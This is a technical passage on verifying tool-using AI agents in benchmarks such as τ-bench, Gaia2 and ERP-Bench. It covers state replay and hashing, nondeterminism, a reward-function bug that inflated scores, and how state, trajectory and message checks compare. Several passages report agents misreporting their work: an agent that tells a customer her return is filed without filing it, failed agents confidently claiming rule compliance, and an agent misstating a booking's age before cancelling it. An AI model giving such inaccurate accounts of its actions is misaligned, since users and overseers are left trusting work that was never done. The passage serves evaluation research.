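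For cancel_reservation, the team added a new booking and its cancellation to the reference actions of six tasks. All six paths failed with both versions of the tool because the extra booking alone made the database differ from the reference end state, so the strict comparison hid the defect. The defect also can't affect an agent that follows the reference actions exactly, since the same seats would be missing from both databases.

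Revising a benchmark's tasks doesn't necessarily fix its tools. Sierra's March 2026 announcement of 𝜏³-Bench lists corrections to expected actions, ambiguous instructions and evaluation criteria in all three older domains, but no repairs to tools. The audit team rechecked the refuel defect in the current code in September 2026 before reporting it to the developers.

### When a simplification is a defect

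Every mock service leaves things out, so the audit has to separate defects from reasonable shortcuts. It counts a simplification as harmless if the agent can read about it. A note in a research paper, a log or a code comment isn't enough. Developers can therefore fix a defect by correcting either the code or the documentation.

The rule works well for the airline's cancellation conditions, because the policy includes the warning "The API does not check that cancellation rules are met". In a trajectory from *The Agent Knew* (2026), an agent told a customer on May 15 that a booking from May 12 was less than 24 hours old, then cancelled it and refunded $490. The tool behaved as described, so the mistake was the agent's, and a benchmark should count it as a failure. The telecom policy has a similar warning that the tool for sending payment requests doesn't check whether a bill is overdue.

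A tool is harder to judge when its docstring doesn't mention a check. In the audit's test call, refuel_data also accepted 40 GB, far above the telecom policy's limit of 2 GB. The docstring doesn't list this limit among the tool's checks, so accepting the amount doesn't contradict the docstring. But the agent gets no warning that the tool won't enforce the limit.

The unreleased seats are also a borderline case. The description of cancel_reservation is "Cancel the whole reservation", and people can disagree about whether that includes freeing the seats. The audit lists the missing release as a finding but leaves it out of its headline results, because the evidence that the tool should release seats comes from the developers' own notes. Yet the audit accepts a similar gap in the tool for changing flights, which also fails to update the flight database, because no text visible to the agent says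 it will. The same reasoning seems to clear cancel_reservation.

Disclosure also doesn't make a score more informative. If MedAgentBench's prompt explained that the benchmark never carries out writes, the agent would no longer be misled and the missing writes would no longer count as a defect under the rule, but the success rate would still measure only whether the agent sent a suitable request. Bellibatlu and colleagues' rule covers only what the agent is told, and they separately recommend that graders check writes against the stored state.

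## Computing the correct end state by replay

Checking an agent's writes against the stored state requires a correct end state for comparison. Writing that state by hand would be slow and error-prone, because the task's author would have to predict every field that the tools change and the exact form in which they store it. It is easier to run the reference actions through the tools and use the resulting state.

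### The replay algorithm

A state check works like this:

1. Load a fresh copy of the starting database.
2. Run the reference actions on it, in order, with the same tools that the agent used.
3. Convert the result to a standard form, a single text that depends only on the database's contents.
4. Hash the text. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Equal texts always have equal fingerprints, and different texts almost certainly have different ones.
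5. Convert and hash the agent's final database in the same way, and compare the two fingerprints.

For Mei Davis, step 2 is a single call, and it changes only her order's record. If an agent sends the refund to another card, one field of that record differs, so the fingerprints differ and r_action is 0.

Step 3 is necessary because a program can store the same data in several ways. An order record contains the same data whether its status or its total is listed first, but the two versions have different hashes. τ-bench's code therefore sorts the fields of each record by name.

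A hash is small and quick to compare, but it doesn't show where two databases differ. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) instead saves the tables before and after a rollout, matches their rows by primary key, and lists the rows that the agent added, deleted or changed. The list lets a developer see whether a rollout failed because of a wrong refund or a stray timestamp.

The fresh copy has to include any other state the tools keep between calls, so *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) isolates cached tool state as well as database rows.

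### Differences that are not errors

Two databases can differ even though the agent did nothing wrong. Most of these differences have one of five causes.

Many tools generate an identifier when they create a record. If an airline's booking tool drew random codes, two identical bookings would have different codes and no agent could pass. τ-bench's tool avoids this by always giving the first new reservation the code HATHAT, the second HATHAU and the third HATHAV. But an agent that makes the right two bookings in the opposite order still fails, because each booking gets the other's code. *AgentSkiller* (2026) avoids both problems by comparing new records by content instead of identifier. If a payment refers to the new booking, the comparison has to translate that reference as well.

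Another option is to fix the random numbers. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied this in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps for messages, music and payments. They reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs by a GPT-4o agent, unchanged. Only 42 runs reproduced the original outputs, database changes and grade. When Liu and Lu reset the random-number generator to the same value before every step, 68 did. Most of the mismatches were only in messages about when a login expires, but four runs left different rows in the phone app's database, including different password reset codes. Comparing hashes of the whole database would have failed these four runs, even though the code was identical. AppWorld's own grades didn't change, because its tests check specific requirements.

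Timestamps cause the same trouble if the tools read a real clock. τ-bench's booking tool always records the airline's fixed current time instead. A verifier can also ignore a field such as `updated_at`, as Pysklo and colleagues do. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a collection of mock applications for agents that operate a computer, masks fields such as `lastViewedAt`, so opening a page doesn't count as a change. The verifier can't catch mistakes in a field it ignores, so a designer can safely exclude the time of the last edit from the check, but not the time of a meeting.

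List order matters only for some data. Returning two items has the same result whichever is listed first, so τ-bench's return tool sorts the item numbers before storing them. Liu and Lu sort the rows of whole tables before hashing. But sorting a playlist would hide a change in song order. *CUA-Gym* instead treats every list as ordered, so a difference at any position marks the entire list as changed.

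Equal numbers can produce different text, as with 54 and 54.0. Floating-point arithmetic can also introduce tiny errors. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so an agent that pays two fees separately could end with a slightly different balance from one that pays their sum. Tools can prevent this by rounding each amount when they write it, or by storing money in whole cents.

Free text is the hardest case, because two agents will rarely word a note the same way. The best remedy is to avoid it. For example, τ-bench's tool for cancelling an order accepts only two reasons, "no longer needed" and "ordered by mistake". If a task needs free text, the verifier can ignore the field or, as in *Agent-Diff*, require only that it contain a certain phrase.

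The standard form can also leave out something important, and *VeriEvolve* (2026) lists such gaps for several services. Its snapshots of PostgreSQL databases omit some kinds of objects and parts of large tables, so two different databases could have the same hash. If Notion, a note-taking service, changes how it writes out a page, the graded state can change even though nobody has edited anything.

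### The premises behind the comparison

Using equality with the reference end state as the test of a correct outcome rests on three premises:

- The tools are deterministic, so the reference actions always produce the same end state.
- The reference actions are right, so this end state gives the user what they want and complies with the policy.
- The user's wishes and the policy together allow exactly one end state.

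If the environment is deterministic and the reference actions are correct, it is justified to pass an agent whose final database matches the one produced by replay. Failing every other agent also requires assuming that the task has only one correct outcome, since otherwise a different database might also be correct.

Replay can fail to be deterministic when a tool depends on something outside the database. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) used an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each of 24 saved states five times and ran a fixed program from each copy. The restored copies had identical hashes, but the five continuations differed for 17 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and for 22 when it was 20%. The snapshots had left out the current position in the stream of random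 numbers, and saving it made the replays exact. The final grade was the same in every case, so grades alone would not have revealed the problem.

Liu and Lu found something similar in AppWorld, which keeps its list of login tokens that have been logged out in memory. Two replays ended with matching tables, but the same short program then created a playlist after one and got an authorization error after the other. This premise is fairly safe in τ-bench, because its tools have no random failures and keep their data in the database.

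Replay does not catch a wrong reference action. If the author had typed the wrong card number for Mei's refund, and the tool had accepted it, the replay would store the wrong card and every correct agent would fail. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench's original airline tasks lists known problems with 24 of the 50, including incorrect answer keys, policy contradictions and ambiguous descriptions.

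The premise that a task has only one correct outcome is the hardest to guarantee, because ordinary requests leave choices open. If Mei had asked only to return the bottle and exchange the other goods, an agent could reasonably have done either one after learning that she couldn't have both. Her script prevents this by having her choose the option that saves more money. The scripts for Mei Kovacs's lamp and Yusuf Rossi's keyboard also settle such choices by ranking the alternatives.

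Yao and colleagues used trial runs to find where they needed such rules. When the GPT-4-turbo agent made a sensible choice that the script hadn't settled, the annotator could add a sentence to settle it. The repeated attempts at each shop task were a second check, because a task that an agent almost never passed might be hard, or it might have another valid outcome that the agent chose instead.

This method can only find ambiguities that the test agents run into, so a stronger agent might find a solution that GPT-4-turbo never tried. It also works poorly when agents split evenly between two valid outcomes, because the task would have a success rate of about 50% and the team inspected only tasks with zero or low success.

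### Known faults and known repairs

The telecom domain of τ²-bench takes a different approach, in which a program creates the problem and therefore knows how to solve it. Barres and colleagues start with a simulated phone and account that work, and define small faults to introduce. Each fault comes with functions that cause it, tool calls that repair it and assertions about the repaired state:

```
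fault:       mobile data is off
cause:       switch mobile data off on the simulated phone
repair:      toggle_data()
assertions:  mobile data is on; the speed test reports "excellent"
```

The faults belong to 15 groups. Faults that exclude each other, or are alternatives to each other, share a group, and the generator picks at most one fault from each. For example, a group of two faults and a group of three would give (2 + 1) × (3 + 1) − 1 = 11 possible tasks, because the generator can skip either group but not both. The generator builds a task by joining the functions of the chosen faults, and the list of their repairs becomes the list of reference actions. The 15 groups yield 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues chose the smaller standard set to balance problem types and numbers of faults.

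*Tau3 Bench*, an unofficial guide to the open code, describes how the generator tests each task. The generator creates a fresh simulator, confirms that everything works, introduces the faults, replays the repairs and checks the assertions. Barres and colleagues also verify that the problem remains until the last repair. Without this check, one repair might fix two faults and leave an unnecessary step in the reference actions.

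The agent can't repair some faults, such as a SIM card locked with a PIN, and should transfer the customer to a human. A transfer doesn't change the phone, so the final state is the same as if the agent had given up. For the 32 tasks of this kind, the reward therefore also requires the agent to make the transfer call.

Barres and colleagues had a language model derive the telecom policy last, from the tasks and their solutions. This should make the policy less likely to contradict the reference actions than in τ-bench, where the policy came first.

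The construction guarantees that the repairs work, but other repairs might also work, which is a good reason for the telecom domain to use state assertions. The method suits troubleshooting because there is a working state to return to. Mei's request doesn't involve restoring a working state, because her order was never broken. The correct end state depends on what she wants.

### One specification for the task, the data and the verifier

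A task consists of an instruction, a starting database, a reference solution and a verifier. When different people or separate model calls write these parts, the parts can describe slightly different tasks. For example, the instruction could allow eight days for a delivery while the verifier allows only seven. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) calls this artifact drift and prevents it by generating all four parts from a single specification.

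An expert describes a business process, and an engineer turns the description into a constraint program, a formal list of the decisions to make, the rules they must obey and the quantity to optimize. The pipeline then draws random values for customers, prices, stock and deadlines. A solver looks for a provably best solution to each sample, and the pipeline discards any sample for which it doesn't find one. From each solved sample, the pipeline writes the instruction, fills the database, stores the solution and generates the verifier, so changing a deadline in the specification changes it everywhere it appears.

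Rana and Ivanov used this method to build ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a widely used open-source business system. In one of the easiest tasks, four customers need 4, 7, 12 and 9 privacy panels within six to eight days. That makes 32 panels, but the warehouse has only 27. The panels sell for $442.85 each, and newly bought ones must leave an overall margin of at least 28.7%. There are four offers:

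| Offer | Delivery | Minimum order | Price per panel | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority Shuttle | 6 days | 11 | $278.72 | 37.1% |
| Express Air | 3 days | 3 | $380.63 | 14.0% |
| Bulk Container | 18 days | 18 | $143.53 | 67.6% |
| Scheduled Freight | 12 days | 9 | $253.30 | 42.8% |

Panels from two of the offers would arrive too late, and Express Air leaves too little margin, so only Priority Shuttle can cover the shortage alone. The solver's plan buys 11 panels and assigns them to the customers who need 4 and 7. An agent could also give new panels to the customer who needs 9 and supply the other three customers from stock. Both plans follow the instruction but leave the database in different states.

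Anchor's verifier therefore accepts end states that differ from the reference. A final state gets full marks if it satisfies the constraints, keeps new purchases linked to the customer orders they serve and, if the task has an objective such as minimum spending, matches the solver's best value. This avoids assuming that each task has only one correct outcome, but someone has to write down every rule that makes an outcome correct.

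Rana and Ivanov tested each verifier on two cases where they knew the correct score. Replaying the solver's solution earned full marks on all 300 tasks, so no verifier rejects its own reference solution. An agent that did nothing scored zero on all 300, so no starting database already satisfies its verifier. These tests cover only two end states per task. Rana and Ivanov also checked 16,159 rollouts for any in which an agent satisfied every constraint and still beat the solver's optimum, and found none. Such a rollout would indicate an error in the specification or a gap in the verifier.

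The pipeline needed about 40 hours of experts' time for 29 types of task, plus the engineering work. Generating all 300 tasks then took about 11 minutes, including the time spent on 732 samples that the pipeline discarded. But the shared specification can be wrong. If the expert forgets a business rule, the instruction, the solution and the verifier will all omit it. The controls can't detect the omission, because they come from the same specification.

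### A verifier that left the answer in the database

Replay can go wrong even when the reference actions are right. While comparing agents on 30 shop tasks, Chen (2026, *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*) found a flaw in τ-bench's reward function. The function hashes the agent's database, resets the database, runs the reference actions and hashes the result. It then returns the correct reward but never restores the agent's database, so the environment is left holding the reference end state.

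τ-bench's own runner uses the returned reward and doesn't read the database again, so the flaw doesn't affect it. Chen's harness, the program that ran the agents and recorded their scores, called for a second score after each session had ended. By then it was comparing the reference end state with itself. Even an agent that made no writes and simply said goodbye passed the state check.

Chen had recorded 4,320 rollouts this way, with four agents, six simulated-user models, two user languages and three repetitions. Running the agents again would have produced different conversations, so Chen replayed their recorded tool calls on clean databases. All 33,402 tool results matched the recorded ones character for character. Another 137 rollouts had hit the step limit and never reached the faulty code, and their verdicts did not change in the replay. This is strong evidence that the replay reconstructed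 the agents' real end states.

The harness had recorded 4,194 passes on the state check, but the replay gave only 2,883. Overall success, which also includes the communication check, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%:

| Agent | Recorded success | Success after replay |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |
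| All four | 94.3% | 65.5% |

Correcting the error also moved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from first place to third among the agents, although its original lead was too small to be meaningful. The two leading Qwen models are now clearly ahead of it but too close to each other to rank.

To catch such errors, Chen proposes five invariants that any verifier should satisfy:

- Scoring a rollout doesn't change the state that the verifier is grading.
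- Scoring it twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same state.
- The verdict doesn't depend on the order in which the harness scores rollouts.
- If the verifier crashes partway through, it restores the state and reports the error.
- After the session ends, the database still holds what the agent left, and the record contains no extra actions.

A verifier could satisfy all five and still pass everyone, so Chen adds three controls with known answers:

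- A rollout that does nothing must fail, and so must one that states the required information without making the required writes.
- The reference solution must pass.
- An accepted alternative spelling of a required output must pass.

Chen tested these checks by inserting seven types of defect into verifiers for the shop, the airline and a small artificial domain. The checks caught 54 of the 57 defective versions whose behaviour measurably differed from the original. The three they missed all had the same defect, which hid the verifier's own crashes. Chen designed both the defects and the checks, so the result doesn't show how many unknown defects the checks would find.

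The method also failed to transfer to AppWorld, because AppWorld builds its reference end state only inside its own run loop, where an outside program can't access it. Liu and Lu also found that AppWorld's evaluator can switch which database its export function reads. As a result, when they exported the agent's changes after grading, 10 of their 68 successful replays looked like mismatches. Exporting from the original database objects fixed all ten, and taking a snapshot before the evaluator runs avoids the problem.

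## Comparing states, actions or messages

A verifier can score a rollout by comparing final databases or by checking the agent's tool calls or messages to the customer. The same rollout can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Five success criteria

In the definitions below, s is the backend state at the end of the rollout and s* is the reference end state. C is the list of the agent's tool calls, and C* is a reference list that includes reads. W(C) contains only the successful writes in C.

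| Criterion | The rollout passes if |
|---|---|
| State check | s = s* |
| State assertions | g₁(s) × g₂(s) × … × gₘ(s) = 1, where each g is 1 if a named property holds and 0 if it doesn't |
| Exact trajectory matching | C = C* |
| Write matching | W(C) = W(C*) |
| Communication check | Every required string appears in the agent's messages |

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) uses such a product of state assertions, so the agent fails if any property is missing. For Mei Davis, the assertions could be that her order has the status "return requested", that the water bottle is the only returned item, and that the refund goes to her credit card.

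τ-bench lists a single reference action for Mei's task, but exact trajectory matching needs a longer list. Suppose the list has five calls: find Mei's account, read her order, read the pet bed's record, read the office chair's record, and file the return.

If the tools are deterministic, four of the criteria form a chain from strictest to most lenient:

exact trajectory matching → write matching → state check → state assertions

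A rollout that passes one of these checks also passes every check to its right. Identical calls include identical writes, identical writes produce the same database, and the reference end state satisfies the assertions. The reverse doesn't hold. The communication check is outside this chain because an agent can write anything to the customer, regardless of what it did to the database.

If write matching ignores order, a run can pass it and still fail the state check. This would happen if an agent made two correct airline bookings in the opposite order from the reference, because each booking would get the other's code.

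### Five attempts at the Mei Davis task

The following rollouts each differ from a good one in a single respect:

- Reordered reads: the agent reads the office chair's record before the pet bed's.
- Extra read: it also looks up the water bottle's product record.
- Undone write: it changes Mei's default address by mistake, restores it, and then files the return. (The mistake has to be of this kind, because the shop has no tool for reversing a return or an exchange.)
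- Wrong sum: it files the return but tells Mei that the exchange would have saved $46.14 instead of $41.64.
- No write: it quotes both amounts correctly and tells her the return is filed, but never files it.

| Rollout | Exact trajectory | Writes | State check | Assertions | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered reads | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Extra read | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
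| Undone write | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Wrong sum | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| No write | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The reordered or extra reads are acceptable when serving Mei, so exact trajectory matching is too strict here. The wrong sum and the missing write are real failures, but each passes at least one criterion. τ-bench's reward passes the first three rollouts and fails the other two.

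People can disagree about the undone write, because Mei's record ends up correct but a real shop might have sent a parcel to the wrong address in the meantime.

The state check and the assertions agree on all five rollouts. They would disagree if the agent never restored the address. The database would then differ from the reference end state, but the three assertions about the order would still hold.

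### How benchmarks combine the criteria

τ²-bench has five criteria, and each task selects the ones that count. Barres and colleagues keep the state check and the communication check from τ-bench and add three others:

- Status assertions run predefined functions on the final state, for example to test whether the customer's phone service is connected.
- Natural-language assertions describe something that should have happened in the conversation, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue", for a language model to judge.
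- Action matching requires every reference action to appear somewhere in the trajectory.

This form of action matching is more lenient than write matching because it ignores everything else the agent does. It would pass the agent that changed Mei's address even if the agent never changed it back.

To pass a task, the agent has to satisfy all the criteria selected for it. Most telecom tasks use only status assertions, and those the agent can't solve also require the call that transfers the customer to a human. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), most tasks leave action and communication checks out of the main reward. In such a task, an agent that told the customer the wrong sum would still pass.

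Some newer benchmarks also rely on the state alone. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) tests agents that generate a form for the user to fill in, and counts a session as successful only if it produces exactly the reference database state. This is reasonable because each of its tasks ends with a change to the database.

Adding a criterion can also introduce an error. In one τ²-bench rollout that Vaghasiya and colleagues reviewed, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent made all five expected calls, left the database in the correct state and answered $708, the sum of $402 and $306 for the remaining reservations. The agent failed because the communication check required the string "1628", a total that included flights the customer was cancelling.

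*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, by Patil and colleagues (2025), describes a widely used test of tool calls that checks different tasks in different ways. For simple calls, the test compares abstract syntax trees, which represent a call's function name and arguments as a structure, so differences in spacing don't matter.

The leaderboard's multi-turn tasks use eight simulated services, such as a file system and a trading account. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, examined the code that checks these tasks in the March 2026 release. After each turn, the checker runs the agent's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. The turn passes if two conditions hold:

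- Every service has the same public state in both copies.
- Every result of the reference calls appears among the results that the agent has received so far, in any order.

The second condition is important because many turns only ask for information. Of the 734 turns in the base set, 432 include a write, three require no call, and the other 299 only read. With the state comparison alone, an agent could pass any of these 299 turns by doing nothing. Comparing results shows that the agent obtained the right information, but not that it passed it on.

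Extra calls don't lower the score as long as both conditions hold. An agent that deletes a file and recreates it can get the same score as one that never touches it. The code includes a check on the order of calls, but the developers have disabled it. The checker also ignores hidden fields such as the file system's current directory, so moving to the wrong directory doesn't affect the score unless a later call exposes the mistake.

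The checker compares states after every turn, so an agent has to undo a mistaken write within the same turn. In τ-bench, the agent can undo it at any time before the conversation ends.

*ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) combines more conditions than any of these benchmarks. A rollout has to meet nine obligations, including an exact answer, the exact set of supporting records, and the permitted state change with no others. The agent can make its calls in any order that respects their dependencies. The verifier also records the first obligation that the agent missed, so a failed rollout provides more information than a score of zero.

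### How Gaia2 matches writes

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, compare writes instead of final databases. Their benchmark, developed at Meta, simulates a phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. For each scenario, annotators specify the shortest set of writes that solves it and mark which writes depend on others. The verifier ignores the agent's reads and works as follows:

1. It counts how often the agent used each write tool. The counts have to equal those in the reference.
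2. It sorts the reference writes so that each one comes after the writes it depends on.
3. For each reference write, it looks for an unmatched write by the agent with the same tool and equivalent arguments. Some arguments have to be identical, such as the ID of the email to answer. For others, such as the text of the reply, a language model receives the user's task and both versions and judges whether they are equivalent.
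4. It checks that the agent made the writes in a valid order. If A and B both depend on C, the orders C-A-B and C-B-A pass, but A-C-B fails.
5. If the reference specifies a delay, the agent's write has to fall between 5 seconds before and 25 seconds after the due time.

The rollout passes if every reference write has a match.

In Gaia2, sending a message to the user also counts as a write. In a search task, the agent's answer is the only write, and the verifier compares it with the reference answer. The communication check is therefore a form of write matching that uses a language model instead of a string search.

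Froger and colleagues argue that matching writes offers more control than comparing final states, because it is equivalent to comparing the states after every write. For example, the verifier can distinguish an agent that adds a calendar event correctly the first time from one that puts it in the wrong place and then corrects it. They also find that people can read and annotate a list of writes more easily than the differences between two databases.

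The verifier has to assume that no two writes are equivalent. If the reference sends a message through the Chats app, an agent that uses the Messages app fails. The scenario's instructions therefore have to state any such preference clearly. Comparing final databases would have the same problem, because the two apps store messages separately.

The verifier returned the expected verdict for 98% of 450 hand-labelled trajectories. A language model given all the agent's actions and the criteria in a single prompt did so for 72%. The labels record what the verifier should return, so the 98% may not account for valid solutions that the scenario's author did not anticipate.

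### Outcomes or trajectories

The main argument for scoring outcomes is that most tasks can be completed in many valid ways. If an agent needs six records that don't depend on each other, it can read them in 6! = 720 orders, but exact trajectory matching accepts only one. In training, an agent could receive a negative advantage for a good rollout and learn to copy an arbitrary order.

This argument works well against exact matching, but less well against trajectory-based scoring in general. Gaia2 and *ToolBottleneckBench* both check the agent's calls and still accept them in different orders. However, correct solutions can also differ in the writes themselves. If a calendar tool accepts one or more guests per call, an agent could invite two guests with one call or two, and the calendar would end up the same. Gaia2's count of write calls would reject one of these solutions.

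The main argument for scoring trajectories is that some duties, such as waiting for Mei's "yes", leave no trace in the database. An airline agent that cancels a booking without checking the conditions may also happen to cancel one that qualifies.

Agents often skip such steps in rollouts that pass. *PolicyGuide* (2026) found that in a standard agent's passing rollouts, 25.4% of successful writes in the airline domain and 47.6% in the shop lacked an earlier read that the policy required. A missing read isn't always a serious error, since the customer may already have given the agent the information. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 τ²-bench trajectories with a perfect reward, but it also counts violations that would hardly matter to a customer, such as sending text and a tool call in the same message.

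Developers can build the duty into the service. For example, the return tool could require a code that the shop sends to Mei only after showing her the details. An agent that skipped this step couldn't file the return, so the state check would catch the omission. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark for following long sets of company rules, recommends enforcing such rules in the tools instead of relying on the model to remember them.

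A verifier can also read the conversation. In the formal model behind τ²-bench, the state includes the full history of calls and messages as well as the databases, and natural-language assertions test this history. Whether the state shows that an agent performed a duty therefore depends partly on what the designer counts as state. A program can easily confirm that Mei wrote "yes" before the return, but deciding whether the agent had first explained the details properly may require a model or a person.

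Rewarding a confirmation also requires a user who can give one. τ-bench gives an agent no credit for waiting for Mei's "yes", but the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks penalize waiting. The user's messages in these tasks are fixed in advance, so an agent that asks for permission gets no answer. If it waits without making a call, it fails any turn whose reference solution includes one. Kovalenko and Redchych count 322 turns in the base set whose reference calls make a destructive change, such as deleting a file or sending a message. None of these turns includes a confirmation. In earlier work, they found that a model trained to confirm destructive calls lost about 1.5 points on these tasks.

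State-based scoring also handles read-only tasks poorly. If a customer only asks for the price of a chair, the reference end state equals the starting state, so an agent that never replies passes the state check. The same applies when the agent should refuse a request. Designers can address this with evidence from outside the database, by adding a communication check, comparing tool results as the leaderboard does, or treating the answer as a write as Gaia2 does.

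An evaluation can also report the criteria separately. Vaghasiya and colleagues propose separate scores for tool calls, task completion and the verified outcome. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) proposes four dimensions: what the agent achieved, what resources it used, how well it served the user and whether it followed the rules. Separate scores are more informative for a benchmark, but a trainer using GRPO still has to combine them into one reward.

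### Why the number of writes predicts failure

The choice of criterion can also influence research on why agents fail. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, asked whether all actions contribute equally to failure in τ-bench. For each rollout, they calculated how far the numbers of writes and reads differed from those in a successful reference trajectory:

d_write = |agent's writes − reference writes|

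d_read = |agent's reads − reference reads|

They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each difference is related to the odds of success:

log(odds of success) = b₀ + b₁ × d_write + b₂ × d_read

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds ratio, e^b, is the factor by which the odds change when a difference grows by one:

| Model | Domain | Odds ratio, writes | Odds ratio, reads |
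|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Shop | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Shop | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 0.04 | 0.81 |

For example, a 75% chance of success means odds of 3. For Claude Sonnet 4 in the airline domain, a difference of one write reduces the odds to 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, or a chance of about 11%. A difference of one read reduces them to 3 × 0.81 = 2.43, or about 71%. All six effects for writes are statistically significant, compared with three of the six for reads.

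Cuadron and colleagues conclude that failures stem mainly from errors in writes, but much of this result follows from how the reward is defined. A read can't change the database, so an extra read can't make the state check fail. An extra write usually makes the final database differ from the reference end state, and a missing write almost always does. Even if an agent made as many mistakes in its reads as in its writes, the write errors would therefore still show a much stronger effect on failure.

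The reward doesn't fully determine this result, because the regression counts writes without checking their content. An agent that sends Mei's refund to the wrong card makes one write, as the reference does, so d_write is 0, but the rollout fails. In the rollout with the undone write, d_write is 2, but the rollout passes. If agents usually failed by making the right number of writes with the wrong arguments, the odds ratios for writes would be closer to 1. But an odds ratio doesn't show what share of failures involve the wrong number of writes, which would be more useful for improving an agent.

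The regression probably also underestimates the importance of reads. The reference contains only one of many sensible sets of reads, so differing from it by three reads may not matter, and this noise weakens the measured effect. Bad reads can also cause bad writes. If an agent orders the wrong variant because it skipped the product's record, the write causes the failure directly, but the skipped read was the first mistake.

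An experiment that changes how agents handle writes is better evidence. Cuadron and colleagues built a safeguard that reminds the agent of the relevant rules before each write, asks the user to confirm it, and filters old material out of the agent's context. Writes make up only 14% to 18% of steps, so the safeguard adds fairly few confirmations. It raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate by a relative 28% in the airline domain and 11% in the shop.

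This result supports checking writes before they happen, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from confirmation. The safeguard makes three changes at once, and the simulated user who confirms a write also knows the task's script. A rejected proposal can therefore give the agent information it should have asked for earlier.

### Real changes and descriptions of changes

An agent's account of its work is much easier to collect than a final database, but it is weak evidence. In *HANDBOOK.md*, nearly every failed trajectory ended with a confident statement that the agent had followed the rules. Some benchmarks instead score an output file, such as a calendar file that the agent writes, but this doesn't test whether the agent can change a real calendar.

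Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difference in *STAGE-Claw*. Their benchmark has 40 assistant tasks in which agents use working calendar, email, notes and reminder apps, and a program checks the recorded final state. Liang and colleagues also made a version of each task in which the agent wrote text simulating the expected updates instead of making them. The two models they ran on both versions had higher average scores with text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose from 59.78 to 66.71, and Qwen3.5-Plus's rose from 59.74 to 64.57.

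The team also looked for what caused the score differences across the 80 combinations of model and task. Seven combinations involved execution failures, and the text version scored an average of 76.57 points higher on them. In another 13, the team attributed an average difference of 14.05 points to a mismatch between the simulated and real states. Three had other errors and scored slightly lower with text.

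The seven execution failures contribute about 536 points, more than the total difference of about 470 points across all 80 combinations. The 57 combinations without a listed cause must therefore have scored an average of about four points lower with text. The overall gap depends heavily on a few runs in which the agent failed almost completely with the real tools.

Liang and colleagues conclude that scoring text overestimates what agents can do. This is plausible, but their experiment compares two versions of each task rather than two ways of scoring the same rollout. Describing a calendar entry is easier than creating one, so agents may have scored higher on the text version because the task was easier. The main results also use only one run per model and task. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that permissions, tool software and unstable systems can affect scores in real environments.

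A cleaner experiment would score each rollout from the original tasks twice, once from the final state and once from the agent's description of its changes. In the rollout where the agent tells Mei that her return is filed but never files it, a verifier that relied on the description would pass the agent, while a state check would fail it.

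## Correct work that the check rejects

A state check scores the database itself rather than the agent's description of its work. This removes one source of error, but the check can still reject a correct rollout, which is a false negative. Passing wrong or missing work is a false positive.

False negatives have four main causes, which need different repairs. The task may have another valid outcome, the request may leave out a detail that the answer key contains, the answer key may be wrong, or the verifier may compare something that doesn't matter.

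### Two variants of the Mei Davis task

Suppose Mei wants only to exchange her office chair for the cheapest version, and a red chair and a blue chair share the lowest price. She doesn't care about the colour, so either exchange does exactly what she asked. But each stores a different item number, and the reference end state contains only one of them, so an agent that picks the other chair fails the state check.

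τ-bench had a real case of this kind. An airline customer asked for the second-cheapest flights from New York to San Francisco, and Cuadron and colleagues found two pairs of flights that qualified. The answer key accepted one pair.

Now suppose that only one chair is cheapest, but Mei has two credit cards on file and wants the price difference refunded to "my credit card". The answer key has the refund going to one of the two. A careful agent would ask which card she means. Her script doesn't specify the card, so the language model playing her has to make up an answer, and the agent has roughly an even chance of failing.

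Accepting both outcomes fixes the chair example, because both are right, and naming the card in Mei's script fixes the card example. Cuadron and colleagues read every task in the two original domains and judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions lacked enough detail. Not all of these instructions cause false negatives, since a missing preference matters only if an agent guesses differently from the answer key and the guess is recorded in the database.

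### Wrong answer keys and irrelevant differences

Some answer keys are wrong. In another task on Mei's order, #W2890441, the reference action exchanges item 8069050545 for the same item, although the shop's policy requires an exchange to be for a different option. The exchange tool doesn't enforce this rule.

In two airline tasks, a customer complains about a delay but keeps the reservation. The policy allows compensation only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, yet the answer keys included certificates for $150 and $50. An agent that followed the policy failed both tasks. In another task, the answer key listed seats booked for Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson, but the passengers in the instruction were Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson.

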